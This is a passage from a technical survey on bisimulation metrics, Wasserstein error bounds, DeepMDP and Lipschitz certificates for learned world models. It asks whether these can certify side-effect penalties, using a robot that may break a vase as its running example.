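where p(x, a) stands for the whole distribution over next states and W_d is the Wasserstein distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps every distance between 0 and 1. The distance between states that the Wasserstein distance needs is d itself, so two next states are far apart if their own rewards and successors differ.

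The definition is circular, but it can be solved by setting all distances to 0, computing the right-hand side for every pair, putting the results back in and repeating. The table shows the calculation for the four states with γ = 0.9 and breakage probabilities of 0.10 in s and 0.02 in t.

| Pair | After round 1 | After round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| s and v | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
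| t and v | 0.1 | 0.1018 | 0.118 |
| s and u | 0 | 0.081 | 0.81 |
| t and u | 0 | 0.0882 | 0.882 |
| s and t | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.072 |

Round 1 compares only the immediate rewards, so it separates v from the other states. In round 2, turning the outcomes of s into those of t means moving 0.08 of the probability from u to v, which are 0.1 apart after round 1. The distance between s and t is therefore 0.9 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.0072. In the limit, u and v are 1 apart, and s and t are 0.072 apart. If the breakage probability in t were 0.0999, the limiting distance between s and t would be 0.00009, so a tiny change in probability produces a tiny distance. Two states are still at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

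After n rounds, no distance is more than γ^n below its limit. At γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 459 rounds. Ferns and colleagues also tried a metric based on total variation, which ran 100 to 10,000 times faster on small examples. At high discount factors it was a poor guide to merging, because as they raised the permitted distance, the result changed abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them. They later extended the Wasserstein version to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

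### From state distance to value difference

The metric matters for certificates because it limits how far the best achievable values of two states can differ. Let V_n(x) be the best return from x over n steps, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d_n be the distance after n rounds. At n = 0 all values and distances are 0, so the values differ by no more than the distances. Suppose that is still true at n. One step later,

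|V_{n+1}(x) − V_{n+1}(y)| ≤ max over a of [(1 − γ)|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ|Σ_z (p(z | x, a) − p(z | y, a)) V_n(z)|].

By assumption, V_n has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when d_n measures the distance between states. The sum therefore can't exceed the Wasserstein distance based on d_n, and the whole right-hand side is at most d_{n+1}(x, y). Letting n grow gives

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

In the four-state example the bound is exact. The values of s and t are 0.81 and 0.882, which differ by 0.072.

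Merging states can cause a value error larger than the distance between them, because the model treats one state as another at every step. Ferns and colleagues show that if every state in a group lies within ε of one chosen member, the group's value differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) on the same scale. At γ = 0.99, ε must be 0.00025 or less for this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid, a finer version of the bound followed the shape of the true error well but grew looser as γ rose.

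The metric can also measure a model's error directly. Ferns and colleagues note that a distance between states extends to a distance between whole processes. If we treat the world and its model as two halves of a single process, we can compute the distance from each world state to its counterpart in the model. For the vase that mends itself in the model with probability 0.01 per step, this distance is 0.50 at γ = 0.99, the same as the tight simulation bound. Unlike the simulation lemma, this comparison allows the two halves to have different numbers of states, so it covers representation error. It also differs from the lemma in ignoring errors in how the model divides probability among bisimilar states, because the distance between those states is zero. But it requires the true transition probabilities, which a checker doesn't have.

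### Merging the broken vase with the intact one

Now suppose the robot earns its reward only for crossing the room, and a broken vase doesn't get in its way. Consider two states that have the robot in the same place but differ in whether the vase is intact or broken. Every action earns the same reward in both, so their distance after round 1 is 0. Every action also moves the robot in the same way in both, so each possible next state of the first can be paired with a next state of the second that has the robot in the same place and is at distance 0. The distance therefore stays at 0 in every later round.

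An encoder that followed this metric perfectly would merge the two states, so the computed relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase would be 0 instead of ½. But an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for an intact vase has a value of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, the largest possible difference.

The value bound still holds, because it covers only the reward used in the metric. A certificate based on this bound therefore covers only values built from the rewards or labels that the metric compared.

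An abstraction can still merge a damaged state with an undamaged one when the damage affects the task only slightly. If driving over the shards of a broken vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.01 at every step and changes nothing else, the states with the vase broken and intact are 0.01 apart. An encoder that merges all states within 0.01 of each other will merge these two, because the distance depends on how much the damage reduces task reward, regardless of what the vase was worth.

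### What else the metric could compare

Any other quantity can replace the task reward in the definition, and the proof of the value bound still holds, but fewer states then merge. A room with 100 robot positions, ten vases that are each either intact or broken, and a window that shows the camera 1,000 different cloud patterns has 102,400,000 states. Under the task reward, these merge into at most 100 groups, one for each position.

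A designer could attach labels to states and treat a difference in labels as a reward difference of 1. Adding the single label "some vase is broken" to the task reward gives 200 groups. But this label never changes after the first vase breaks, so the metric merges one broken vase with ten. That brings back the scale problem of the simplest reachability penalty. One label for each vase leaves 102,400 groups and merges only the clouds. A label for the number of intact vases gives just as many groups, because which vases are intact determines where the robot's next move can break one. Labels also require the designer to list what matters, which the penalty was partly meant to avoid.

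Auxiliary rewards can serve the same purpose if the metric uses the largest difference in any of them. The value bound then holds for each auxiliary reward and for any weighted average of them. Adding a reward can only split groups of states, and the abstraction still omits a vase that none of the rewards depend on.

One could instead compute a separate metric for each auxiliary reward and take the largest of the resulting distances. This merges more states, sometimes too many. Suppose two vases share a shelf. In one state, a push knocks down both or neither with equal chance. In another, it knocks down exactly one, and each vase is equally likely to fall. Each vase has a ½ chance of breaking in both states, so both separate metrics give a distance of 0. That is good enough for a side-effect penalty, which adds up separate values. A latent model that has to predict its own next state needs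 the combined metric, which distinguishes the two states.

Relative reachability needs goal-conditioned rewards, one for reaching each target state. With a target for every state, no two states have all the same rewards, so even states that differ only in their clouds stay separate. Allowing a larger distance doesn't help much, because the metric compares two states under the same action, including the noop. In a still room, a robot at the target and a robot one step away both stay put under the noop. The first collects the target's reward forever and the second never does, so the distance is 1. Yet at γ = 0.99 their reachabilities of that target are 1 and 0.99, so the bound is true but vacuous.

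Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe these distances as a game. One player picks a state and an action to expose a difference, and the other looks for the best match from the second state. In the "lax" metric, the matching player may choose a different action. This still doesn't help with the robot one step from its target, because a robot already at the target can't imitate one that stays away. A one-sided comparison would help. If we measure only how well the robot one step away can match the robot at the target, it moves to the target and loses one step of reward, so the distance is 0.01. A one-sided comparison is enough for relative reachability, which counts only losses. Zurek and colleagues also propose one-sided, or directed, metrics, but their purpose is to keep distances finite without discounting, where the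 usual recursion can have infinitely many solutions.

A metric can also be defined without rewards, but some other difference between states must replace the reward term. Deleting the term would leave only γ times a Wasserstein distance based on d, and the only solution would be d = 0 for every pair of states. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses differences in what the agent can control, and *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) fits latent distances to a comparison of the dynamics under the current policy.

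In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) instead train an agent to learn skills with recognisably different outcomes, an objective known as empowerment, and train encoders to keep whatever helps to identify the skill from its outcome. They prove that, under two conditions, the encoders separate all states that differ in something the agent can influence, or in something that affects what it can influence. The conditions are that the relevant dynamics are deterministic and that, for any two states, there is a third from which the agent can reach both in n steps. The second condition can hold even when damage is irreversible, since an agent that starts with an intact vase can either break it or leave it intact.

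When actions have random outcomes, the encoders can merge states that carry different risks. In the paper's counterexample, two states each have an action that always leads to outcome J and one that always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 in one state and 0.5 in the other. The best set of skills never uses this third action because its outcome is less distinctive, so the encoders merge the two states. If J is a broken vase, the latent state no longer shows whether the third action has a 20% or a 50% chance of breaking it.

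| What the metric or encoder compares | Groups left out of 102,400,000 | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 100 | All vases |
| Task reward and "some vase is broken" | 200 | All damage after the first vase |
| Task reward and a label or auxiliary reward for each vase | 102,400 | Anything nobody listed |
| One reward for each target state | 102,400,000 | Nothing, but the bound can be vacuous |
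| What the agent can influence (empowerment) | 102,400 if deterministic | Some differences in risk |

### Encoders trained to match the metric

The exact metric takes a lot of computation, because each round requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and every action (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021, *MICo*). For 200 states and five actions, that is 200,000 small optimisation problems, repeated 459 times for the accuracy mentioned above. Camera images have far too many states for this computation. Estimates of the metric from sampled transitions are also usually biased.

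Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train a neural encoder instead. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), draws pairs of observations i and j from past experience and encodes them as latent states z_i and z_j. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between z_i and z_j closer to

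|r_i − r_j| + γ W₂(p̂(z_i, a_i), p̂(z_j, a_j)),

where p̂ is a learned latent transition model. Their purpose was to make a driving agent ignore clouds and other details that don't affect its reward. To a robot with a task reward, a vase can be one of those details.

DBC departs from the exact definition in three ways. It uses the actions the agent took instead of a maximum over all actions, so the metric describes only the current policy. It takes transition probabilities from the learned model, so the model's errors enter the distance used to train the encoder. And because the model's predictions are Gaussian, DBC can compute the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ from means and variances alone. For example, an outcome of +1 or −1 with equal chance has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does an outcome that is 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chance. The distance between Gaussians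 fitted to these two outcomes is 0, although only the second outcome includes a rare large change.

MICo simplifies the Wasserstein distance in another way. It draws the next states of x and y independently and averages the distance between them, whereas the exact metric pairs the next states to make that average as small as possible. An agent can learn MICo's average from sampled transitions in the same way it learns a value function, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions.

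A drawback of the MICo distance is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. In the four-state example at γ = 0.9, two independent passes through the narrow gap end differently with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, so on the scale from 0 to 1 the distance from s to itself is 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. The distance from s to t is only about 0.104, so s is closer to t than to itself, though both figures are valid upper bounds on the difference in value.

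For side effects, the restriction to one policy is a bigger problem than either shortcut. Castro and colleagues prove that the MICo distance is an upper bound on the difference between two states' values under the current policy. But reachability and auxiliary values depend on what the agent could do under other policies. Suppose a robot's action may lock the door to a back room that the robot never enters under its current policy. Even if a label marks when the robot is in the back room, the locked and unlocked states never produce different labels under that policy, so their on-policy distance is 0. Yet the reachability of the back room falls from nearly 1 to 0 when the door locks. The exact metric would keep the two states apart because it takes a maximum over all actions, including going through the door.

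### What tests of the encoders found

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five methods of this kind, including DBC and MICo, on simulated control tasks with added distractions. The agent received numerical state variables in 20 tasks and images in 14, and the tests covered 370 combinations of task and noise. They also tested two agents without a metric loss, SAC and DeepMDP. SAC, a standard algorithm, trained its encoder only through its estimates of future reward. DeepMDP used a latent model that Gelada and colleagues had linked to bisimulation.

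Besides rewards, they measured how well each encoder removed noise, using a denoising factor of (Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos). Pos is the average latent distance between observations that show the same task-relevant state with different noise, and Neg is the average latent distance between randomly chosen observations. A perfect encoder has a factor of 1.

DBC came last overall in these benchmarks. SimSR did best on numerical tasks and RAP did best on image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors. Much of the better methods' advantage came from other components. Adding a standard normalisation layer raised DeepMDP's average score on an easy finger-turning task from 327 to 955 out of 1,000. SimSR scored 935 with the same layer, and DBC scored 194.

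Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders with only the metric loss, on data collected by a SAC agent. These encoders removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next latent state. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally did not help.

Part of the explanation is theoretical. The exact metric puts two observations at distance 0 if they differ only in noise that changes independently of everything else and doesn't affect the reward. Luo and colleagues show that the on-policy version can lose this property if the policy's actions depend on the noise, which can happen even with an optimal policy. In practice, the sampled rewards also come from older policies, and other training losses push the encoder away from the metric.

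None of these tests measured whether an encoder keeps information about a vase, because the added noise always changed independently of the agent. A high denoising factor is therefore not evidence that an encoder preserves information about side effects. A checker would also need an upper limit on the true distance between merged states, which the denoising factor does not provide. That limit has to come from another source, such as an estimate based on samples.

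In 2026, Bastankhah and colleagues tested a case closer to the vase problem by running DBC in a two-dimensional maze with five added noise variables. When they rewarded the agent for approaching a point, the encoder responded to both coordinates. When they rewarded only the horizontal coordinate, the encoder became much less sensitive to the vertical one, although the agent could still move vertically.

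The same experiments also produced the opposite error. The encoder mostly ignored noise that was independent from one step to the next, but it responded considerably more to noise that was correlated over time. The reward never depended on the noise, so the exact metric would have merged states that differed only in the noise. But the learned transition model could predict correlated noise, and those predictions entered the training target. An encoder trained this way can therefore keep harmless detail while discarding something the agent controls.

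Rare rewards cause a more complete failure, which *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses. An agent with sparse rewards observes almost no reward differences, so all distances shrink towards 0 and the representation collapses. A label for broken vases would have the same problem in data where no vase has broken, because it would always be "intact". The paper replaces observed rewards with predictions from a learned model, and its theorem relies on random error in those predictions to keep distances above 0. This prevents the collapse, but prediction error alone carries no information about broken vases that are missing from the data.

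## Bounds from smooth dynamics and learned latent states, 2018 to 2019

The simulation lemma measures error by total variation, under which a prediction that misses by a centimetre is completely wrong. The Wasserstein distance measures the same error as one centimetre, but a bound that uses it has to allow for the error's later effects, since a centimetre may determine whether the robot's elbow hits the vase. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics limits how much an error can grow from one step to the next. Asadi and colleagues derived an error bound from this constant in 2018, and Gelada and colleagues extended the approach to learned latent states in 2019.

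### How an error grows during a rollout

Suppose the model's one-step prediction is within Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth for every state and action. Let e(t) be the distance between the true and predicted distributions over states after t steps of the same actions. After one more step, the two distributions can differ because the model started the step from the wrong distribution and because its prediction of that step can be off by up to Δ.

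To separate these, Asadi and colleagues insert a third distribution, which the model would predict if it started the step from the true distribution. This distribution and the actual prediction come from the same model with different starting points. If the model's Lipschitz constant is K, they are at most K·e(t) apart. The inserted distribution and the true one have the same starting point but follow different dynamics, so they are at most Δ apart. Adding the two distances gives

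e(t + 1) ≤ K·e(t) + Δ,

and applying this n times gives

e(n) ≤ K^n·e(0) + Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

In the published theorem, the world and the model start from the same distribution, so e(0) = 0 and only the second term remains. But the recursion holds for any starting distance, so e(0) can stand for a representation error if latent states and true states have the same units. For example, if an encoder reads a camera image and places the robot a centimetre too far to the left, e(0) is 0.01 metres. The representation error then enters the formula once and K multiplies it at every step, while a new transition error enters at each step.

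The table shows the result after 50 steps.

| K | Error from Δ = 0.01 alone | Added by e(0) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |

With K = 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds Δ/(1 − K) = 0.1, however long the rollout lasts. With K = 1, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With K = 1.1, it grows exponentially, and after 42 steps the bound is vacuous in a room 5 metres across because it exceeds the room's width.

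The inserted distribution could instead be the one the world would produce from the model's predicted distribution. The same argument then uses the Lipschitz constant of the world, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two constants. This helps a checker, which can examine the model but not the world. No smaller bound is possible from K and Δ alone, because the error equals the bound when the world multiplies a number by K at each step and the model multiplies it by K and adds Δ.

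The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy that reacts to the state may choose different actions in the true and predicted states, which can increase the difference between them. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) covers such policies for deterministic worlds. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f and the policy has constant L_π, the growth factor becomes L_f(1 + L_π). Even with L_f = 1, a policy with L_π = 0.1 gives the growth factor of 1.1 in the table's last row.

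This factor can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an action a moves a robot from position x to x + a, and the robot's policy steers it back towards 0 by choosing a = −0.5x. The distance between two such robots halves at every step. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so the formula's bound on that distance grows by half at every step.

### From predicted states to values

If the reward depends only on the state and has Lipschitz constant K_R, the expected rewards at step n differ by at most K_R·e(n). Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

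|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ K_R·e(0)/(1 − γK) + γK_RΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

Asadi and colleagues proved the second term, and the same argument gives the first when e(0) is nonzero. They state their theorem only for K below ½, but the proof works for any K below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, a transition error contributes 99 times as much as an encoding error of the same size, because the transition error recurs at every step.

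The bound is useful only if states that are close together also have similar rewards. Asadi and colleagues tested this on 100,000 randomly generated ten-state processes, each paired with a random wrong model. In one version, each state's reward was its index number, so neighbouring states had similar rewards. The model's Wasserstein error then correlated strongly with its value error and was a better predictor of it than total variation. When the rewards were random, the Wasserstein distance had no advantage.

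A designer who wants to protect a vase therefore needs a distance measure that places "intact" and "broken" far enough apart. When the latent states are learned, training determines that measure.

### DeepMDP's two losses

In a DeepMDP, an encoder φ maps each state s to a latent state φ(s). The latent model then predicts a reward r̄(φ(s), a) and a distribution p̄(φ(s), a) over next latent states. Gelada and colleagues measure its errors with two losses:

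L_R(s, a) = |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W(φp(s, a), p̄(φ(s), a)).

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between latent distributions, and φp(s, a) is the distribution of latent states produced by taking action a in state s in the real environment and encoding the next state. The global losses L_R and L_P are the largest values of these errors over all states and actions.

Representation error no longer needs its own term. If the encoder merges two states whose rewards differ by 1, the model predicts a single reward for both and is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Similarly, merging states with different next latent states produces a transition loss. So if the model has to predict an auxiliary reward of 1 for an intact vase, an encoder that merges intact and broken vases causes an L_R of at least 0.5. If the only reward is for crossing the room, the same encoder can have reward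 and transition losses of 0.

### Proof of the value bound

Take a policy that chooses actions from latent states. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of following it from the start. A bar marks the same quantities in the latent model. Let K_V be the Lipschitz constant of the model's value functions, and D the largest difference between Q(s, a) and Q̄(φ(s), a) over all states and actions. As in the proof of the simulation lemma, subtracting the two values, and adding and subtracting the model's value of the true next state, gives

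Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a) = [r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)] + γ E_p[V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′))] + γ(E_p[V̄(φ(s′))] − E_p̄[V̄(z)]),

where E_p averages over the true next states s′ and E_p̄ over the predicted next latent states z.

1. The difference in rewards is at most L_R.
2. The second part averages value errors at the next states. Each is at most D, because the policy chooses the same actions in s′ and φ(s′), so this part is at most γD.
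3. The third part applies one function, V̄, to two distributions that are at most L_P apart. A function with Lipschitz constant K_V turns that distance into a difference of at most K_V·L_P, so this part is at most γK_V L_P.

Hence D ≤ L_R + γK_V L_P + γD, and solving for D gives

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γK_V L_P)/(1 − γ).

The simulation lemma extended to maxima such as reachability because it held for every policy. That argument fails here because the bound covers only policies that act on latent states and have smooth values in the model, and the world's best policy may do neither. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove the bound separately for the best achievable values. The same three steps work with the best action's value in place of the policy's average, because the maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. The bound thus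 covers auxiliary values whose rewards are smooth in the latent state, but not those that reward reaching one exact target.

### How smooth the model has to be

K_V depends on two other constants of the model. K_R is the Lipschitz constant of its reward function. K_P is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two latent states when the agent takes the same action in both. With no steps of lookahead, all values are 0 and so is their Lipschitz constant. If the constant for n steps is K_n, adding another step gives at most

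K_(n+1) = K_R + γK_P·K_n.

If γK_P is less than 1, these constants approach

K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P).

The formula gives a finite K_V only if K_P is below 1/γ, so Gelada and colleagues assume that it is. They call this a relatively strong assumption in practice, but note that it is unnecessary if every episode ends after a finite time. Even then, K_V can be enormous, because it grows like the rollout error above.

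Suppose γ = 0.99 and K_R = K_P = 1. Then K_V is 100 and the value bound is 100·L_R + 9,900·L_P. With rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100, so the bound is informative only if L_P is below about 0.01. The table lists the figures for other values of K_P, with K_R = 1 and L_R = 0.

| K_P | K_V | L_P at which the bound becomes vacuous | L_P for an error of at most 5% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
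| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| 1.005 | 198 | 0.0051 | 0.00026 |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| 1.0101 or more | None | No bound | No bound |

The formula in the row for K_P = 1 is the classical simulation lemma with L_P in place of the misplaced probability ε_T/2. Smoothness therefore gives a tighter bound than the lemma if L_P is smaller than the misplaced probability, as in the example of the missing centimetre, or if K_P is below 1.

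Permanent damage excludes the second case. If the agent does nothing, an intact vase stays intact and a broken one stays broken, so under any distance that separates the two states, they are as far apart after the step as before. A latent model that represents permanent damage correctly therefore has a K_P of at least 1, and at γ = 0.99 the assumption leaves only the range from 1 to 1.0101.

The model of the self-mending vase seems to do better, but only because it wrongly predicts that the damage heals, which brings K_P below 1. It gives a broken vase a 0.01 chance of mending at each step, so with a distance of 1 between the broken and intact states, K_P is 0.99. K_V is then about 50, and after rescaling to [0, 1] the bound is 0.50, which equals the actual error (the classical lemma gave 0.99).

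Collisions, however, raise K_P. Suppose shifting the robot's path by one centimetre raises the chance of breaking the vase steadily from 0 to 1. Let the distance between two states be the difference in position in metres, plus c if the vase is broken in only one of them. A small shift of δ metres changes the chance of breakage by 100δ, so after the step the states are δ + 100δc apart, and K_P is 1 + 100c. Keeping K_P below 1.0101 requires c to be less than about 0.0001. But an auxiliary reward of 1 for an intact vase then has a Lipschitz constant of 1/c, which is roughly 10,000 or more.

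The best compromise is a c of about 0.00005, which gives a K_V of about 4 million. The bound is then informative only if the model predicts the robot's position to within a quarter of a micrometre, which is more accuracy than any robot needs to avoid a vase. The requirement is so strict because the formula allows the worst stretching to happen at every step, even though a vase can break only once.

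For dynamics that are far from smooth, Gelada and colleagues suggest measuring the transition loss with another distance. With total variation, the largest possible value replaces K_V and the model needs no smoothness. The result is the simulation lemma with an encoder. However, in a continuous latent space, a prediction that is close but not exact again counts as completely wrong, so this version suits discrete latent states better.

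Removing the discount factor doesn't help with permanent damage either. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, make the same assumption about the discount factor and the Lipschitz constant in their discounted bounds, but they also bound the error in long-run average costs without a factor of 1/(1 − γ). One version of that bound requires that, for every state and action, the next state has at least some fixed chance of being drawn from one common distribution. No such distribution exists for a vase, because if the agent does nothing, an intact vase stays intact and a broken one stays broken.

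### What the encoder may merge

The value bound also limits how different two states can be if the encoder places them close together. Going from state s₁ to its latent state changes the value by at most the bound, and so does going from the latent state of s₂ back to s₂. Between the two latent states, the value changes by at most K_V times their distance. Gelada and colleagues add these three amounts to get

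|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K_V·d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + 2(L_R + γK_V L_P)/(1 − γ).

If the encoder merges the two states, their latent distance is 0 and only the last term remains. With the earlier constants (γ = 0.99 and K_R = K_P = 1), an exact reward model and an L_P of 0.0005, that term is 9.9 out of a possible 100, so the encoder cannot have merged two states whose values differ by more than 9.9.

A similar theorem limits the bisimulation metric, which compares all future rewards of two states. On its scale from 0 to 1, the distance between s₁ and s₂ is at most

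(1 − γ)K_V·d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + 2(L_R + γK_V L_P),

with K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P). For merged states with the same figures, this is about 0.10. The theorem therefore provides the upper limit on the true distance between merged states that tests of noise removal could not give. It does so without computing the metric or comparing pairs of states, since each loss concerns a single state and action. The limit covers only differences in the rewards the model was trained to predict, and it requires the worst loss over all states.

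### Averages in place of worst cases

Because training data rarely cover every state, Gelada and colleagues also prove a second set of bounds with local losses, which average L_R(s, a) and L_P(s, a) over the states and actions that a given policy visits in the long run. For that policy, the average value error over the same visits is at most

(local L_R + γK_V·local L_P)/(1 − γ).

Only the second step of the proof changes. It requires the average error at the next states to equal the average error at the visited states, which holds because the next states follow the same distribution as the visited ones in the long run.

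A bound on the average error still allows large errors in rarely visited states. The bound for one particular state is the average bound divided by the share of time the policy spends there. For a state that accounts for one step in a thousand, it is a thousand times the average bound, and for a state the policy never visits, there is no bound. The theorem that compares two states by their latent distance has a local version with the same division. Gelada and colleagues only speculate that a local version of the link to bisimulation exists.

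### What the experiments trained

In their DeepMDP experiments, Gelada and colleagues minimised local losses on sampled transitions. They assumed that both the world and the model were deterministic, so the Wasserstein distance reduces to the ordinary distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next state.

This simplification matters for side effects that happen by chance. Suppose passing through the gap breaks the vase with probability 0.10, and the encoder places an intact vase at 0 and a broken one at 1. The single prediction with the smallest average distance from the outcomes is 0, so a deterministic model trained this way would predict an intact vase every time. Its transition loss would be 0.10, ten times the level at which the bound becomes vacuous for K_P = 1.

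Training included a penalty on the size of the networks' gradients at sampled points, to keep the Lipschitz constants small. The penalty encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee that K_P stays below 1/γ.

The first test environment was DonutWorld, in which an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. The agent observes images of 32 × 32 pixels, although two coordinates fully describe its position. From these images, a DeepMDP with a two-dimensional latent space learned distances that matched the agent's real position. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the images, learned less meaningful distances even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect. The difference between real and predicted returns over rollouts of 1,000 steps also fell as training reduced the losses.

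A second version had four identical tracks, with the agent starting on one at random and unable to change tracks. The DeepMDP learned latent states that were almost the same for all four tracks. This is correct for predicting the running reward, but the agent can reach completely different places from each track. If a one-way door led from one track to another, a penalty computed from these latent states would barely change when the agent went through it.

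The two losses also conflicted during training. If the encoder maps every state to the same point, the transition loss is 0 because there is nothing left to predict. Only the reward loss discourages this. In DonutWorld, the encoder stayed near this solution for a few thousand iterations before reaching a useful one. On Atari games, Gelada and colleagues found that an encoder trained only on the DeepMDP losses collapsed to a single latent state.

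A low transition loss alone is therefore no evidence of a good model. Even without a collapse, shrinking all latent distances tenfold reduces the transition loss L_P tenfold but raises the Lipschitz constant K_R tenfold, so the bound stays the same. A certificate needs both the losses and the Lipschitz constants.

The main Atari experiments added the DeepMDP losses to the training objective of C51, an agent that learns values without planning in a model. This improved scores on nearly all of the 60 games, with three runs per game. Predicting the next latent state worked better than reconstructing the current screen or predicting the next screen. The transition loss alone did as well as both losses together, while the reward loss alone made performance collapse in Seaquest. These results support using DeepMDP to train an encoder for playing games. They don't test whether the latent model's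 values were accurate enough for a certificate, because the agents did not plan with the model.

### Planning by distance to a goal

In more recent latent world models, latent distances have a more direct role. Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, study a planner that simulates many candidate action sequences and picks the one whose final latent state is closest to the encoded goal. They prove that its choice is worse than the best candidate by at most

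2[e/ℓ + (1 + η)ε_rel + ηM].

Here e is the largest error in the predicted final states, and ℓ is the scale of the latent distances. The distortion ε_rel is the largest error in the relative distances between states, η measures a mismatch in overall scale, and M is the largest distance from a candidate to the goal. Like the rollout formula, this one includes both prediction error and representation error, but it has no growth factor because e is the error at the end of the rollout and already includes any growth along the way.

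The distortion compares the planner's latent states with features from an earlier stage of the same encoder, so it can reveal only information lost after that stage. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Fang and colleagues used a state's distance from the training data to predict whether the planner would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this predictor scored 0.76 with the earlier features and 0.44 with the latent states used for planning.

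Their training method therefore preserves the relative distances of the earlier features. In a two-room navigation task, it raised the success rate on less familiar episodes from 41.2% to 61.0%. The drop from 0.76 to 0.44 matters for side-effect checks because it suggests that an encoder may compute useful information about unfamiliar states without passing it to the planner.

### Certifying a Lipschitz constant

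K_R and K_P are properties of the learned model, whose networks a checker can inspect. They are still hard to determine, because each is a maximum over all pairs of inputs.

Sampling pairs and taking the largest ratio gives only a lower limit on the constant. Suppose a model's predictions change steeply within a band one centimetre wide in a room 5 metres across, and gently everywhere else. A random position has a 1 in 500 chance of falling in the band, so there is a 0.82 probability that 100 random test positions all miss it. In that case the estimated constant would be small, and the check would miss the one place where the robot might hit the vase. More samples reduce this risk, but the result is still only a lower limit.

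Asadi and colleagues get an upper limit on a network's constant by bounding the constant of each layer and multiplying the bounds. This works because the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. Adding a fixed number to each unit has a constant of 1, and so does ReLU, which sets negative numbers to 0. For a weight matrix and ordinary straight-line distance, they use the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

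Such limits can be very loose. A layer of 32 units that only copies its input has a true constant of 1, but the formula gives √32, or about 5.7. For three such layers, the product is about 181. Using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, avoids this problem because it is 1 for the copying layer. But multiplying spectral norms still ignores cancellation between layers. If one layer maps x to the pair (x, x) and the next subtracts the second number from the first, the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2.

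At γ = 0.99, a product of layer constants would have to stay below 1.0101 to certify DeepMDP's assumption. A designer could enforce this by scaling down the weights, but the network may then be unable to reproduce steep changes in the world. Timor and colleagues likewise note that a smaller Lipschitz constant tightens their own bound only if the prediction error doesn't rise enough to offset the improvement.

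Asadi and colleagues observed this trade-off in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained models with different caps on the weights, trained a policy inside each chosen model, and ran the policy in the actual task. For the cart and pole, they trained 20 models for each cap on 15,000 transitions and used the one with the median validation error. In both tasks, an intermediate cap gave the best policy.

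### How loose the bounds are in tests

Timor and colleagues tested their version of the bound, which adds a learned reward model, on 525 combinations of a deterministic world, a policy and an imperfect model. They built these test cases themselves and could calculate the Lipschitz constants from formulas, so they did not have to measure those of a neural network. The bound held in every case. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 29 on linear control problems and 286 on a set of synthetic problems.

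In the tightest cases of both sets, however, the actual error was more than 99.8% of the bound, so a designer can't safely divide the bound by 29. The bound also requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, and Timor and colleagues leave open the case where it is 1 or more. At γ = 0.99, this quantity is 1.485 for the robot that steers back towards 0, so the theorem doesn't cover that robot, even though its errors shrink at every step.

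A bound can avoid Lipschitz constants by stopping one step earlier in the proof. Zhou and colleagues give such a bound for a world and model that share the same states, which measures transition error by how much it changes the expected value of the next state. In the DeepMDP proof, the same idea replaces γK_V L_P, the bound on the third part, with γL_V, where L_V is the largest difference between E_p[V̄(φ(s′))] and E_p̄[V̄(z)] over all states and actions. The full bound is then (L_R + γL_V)/(1 − γ).

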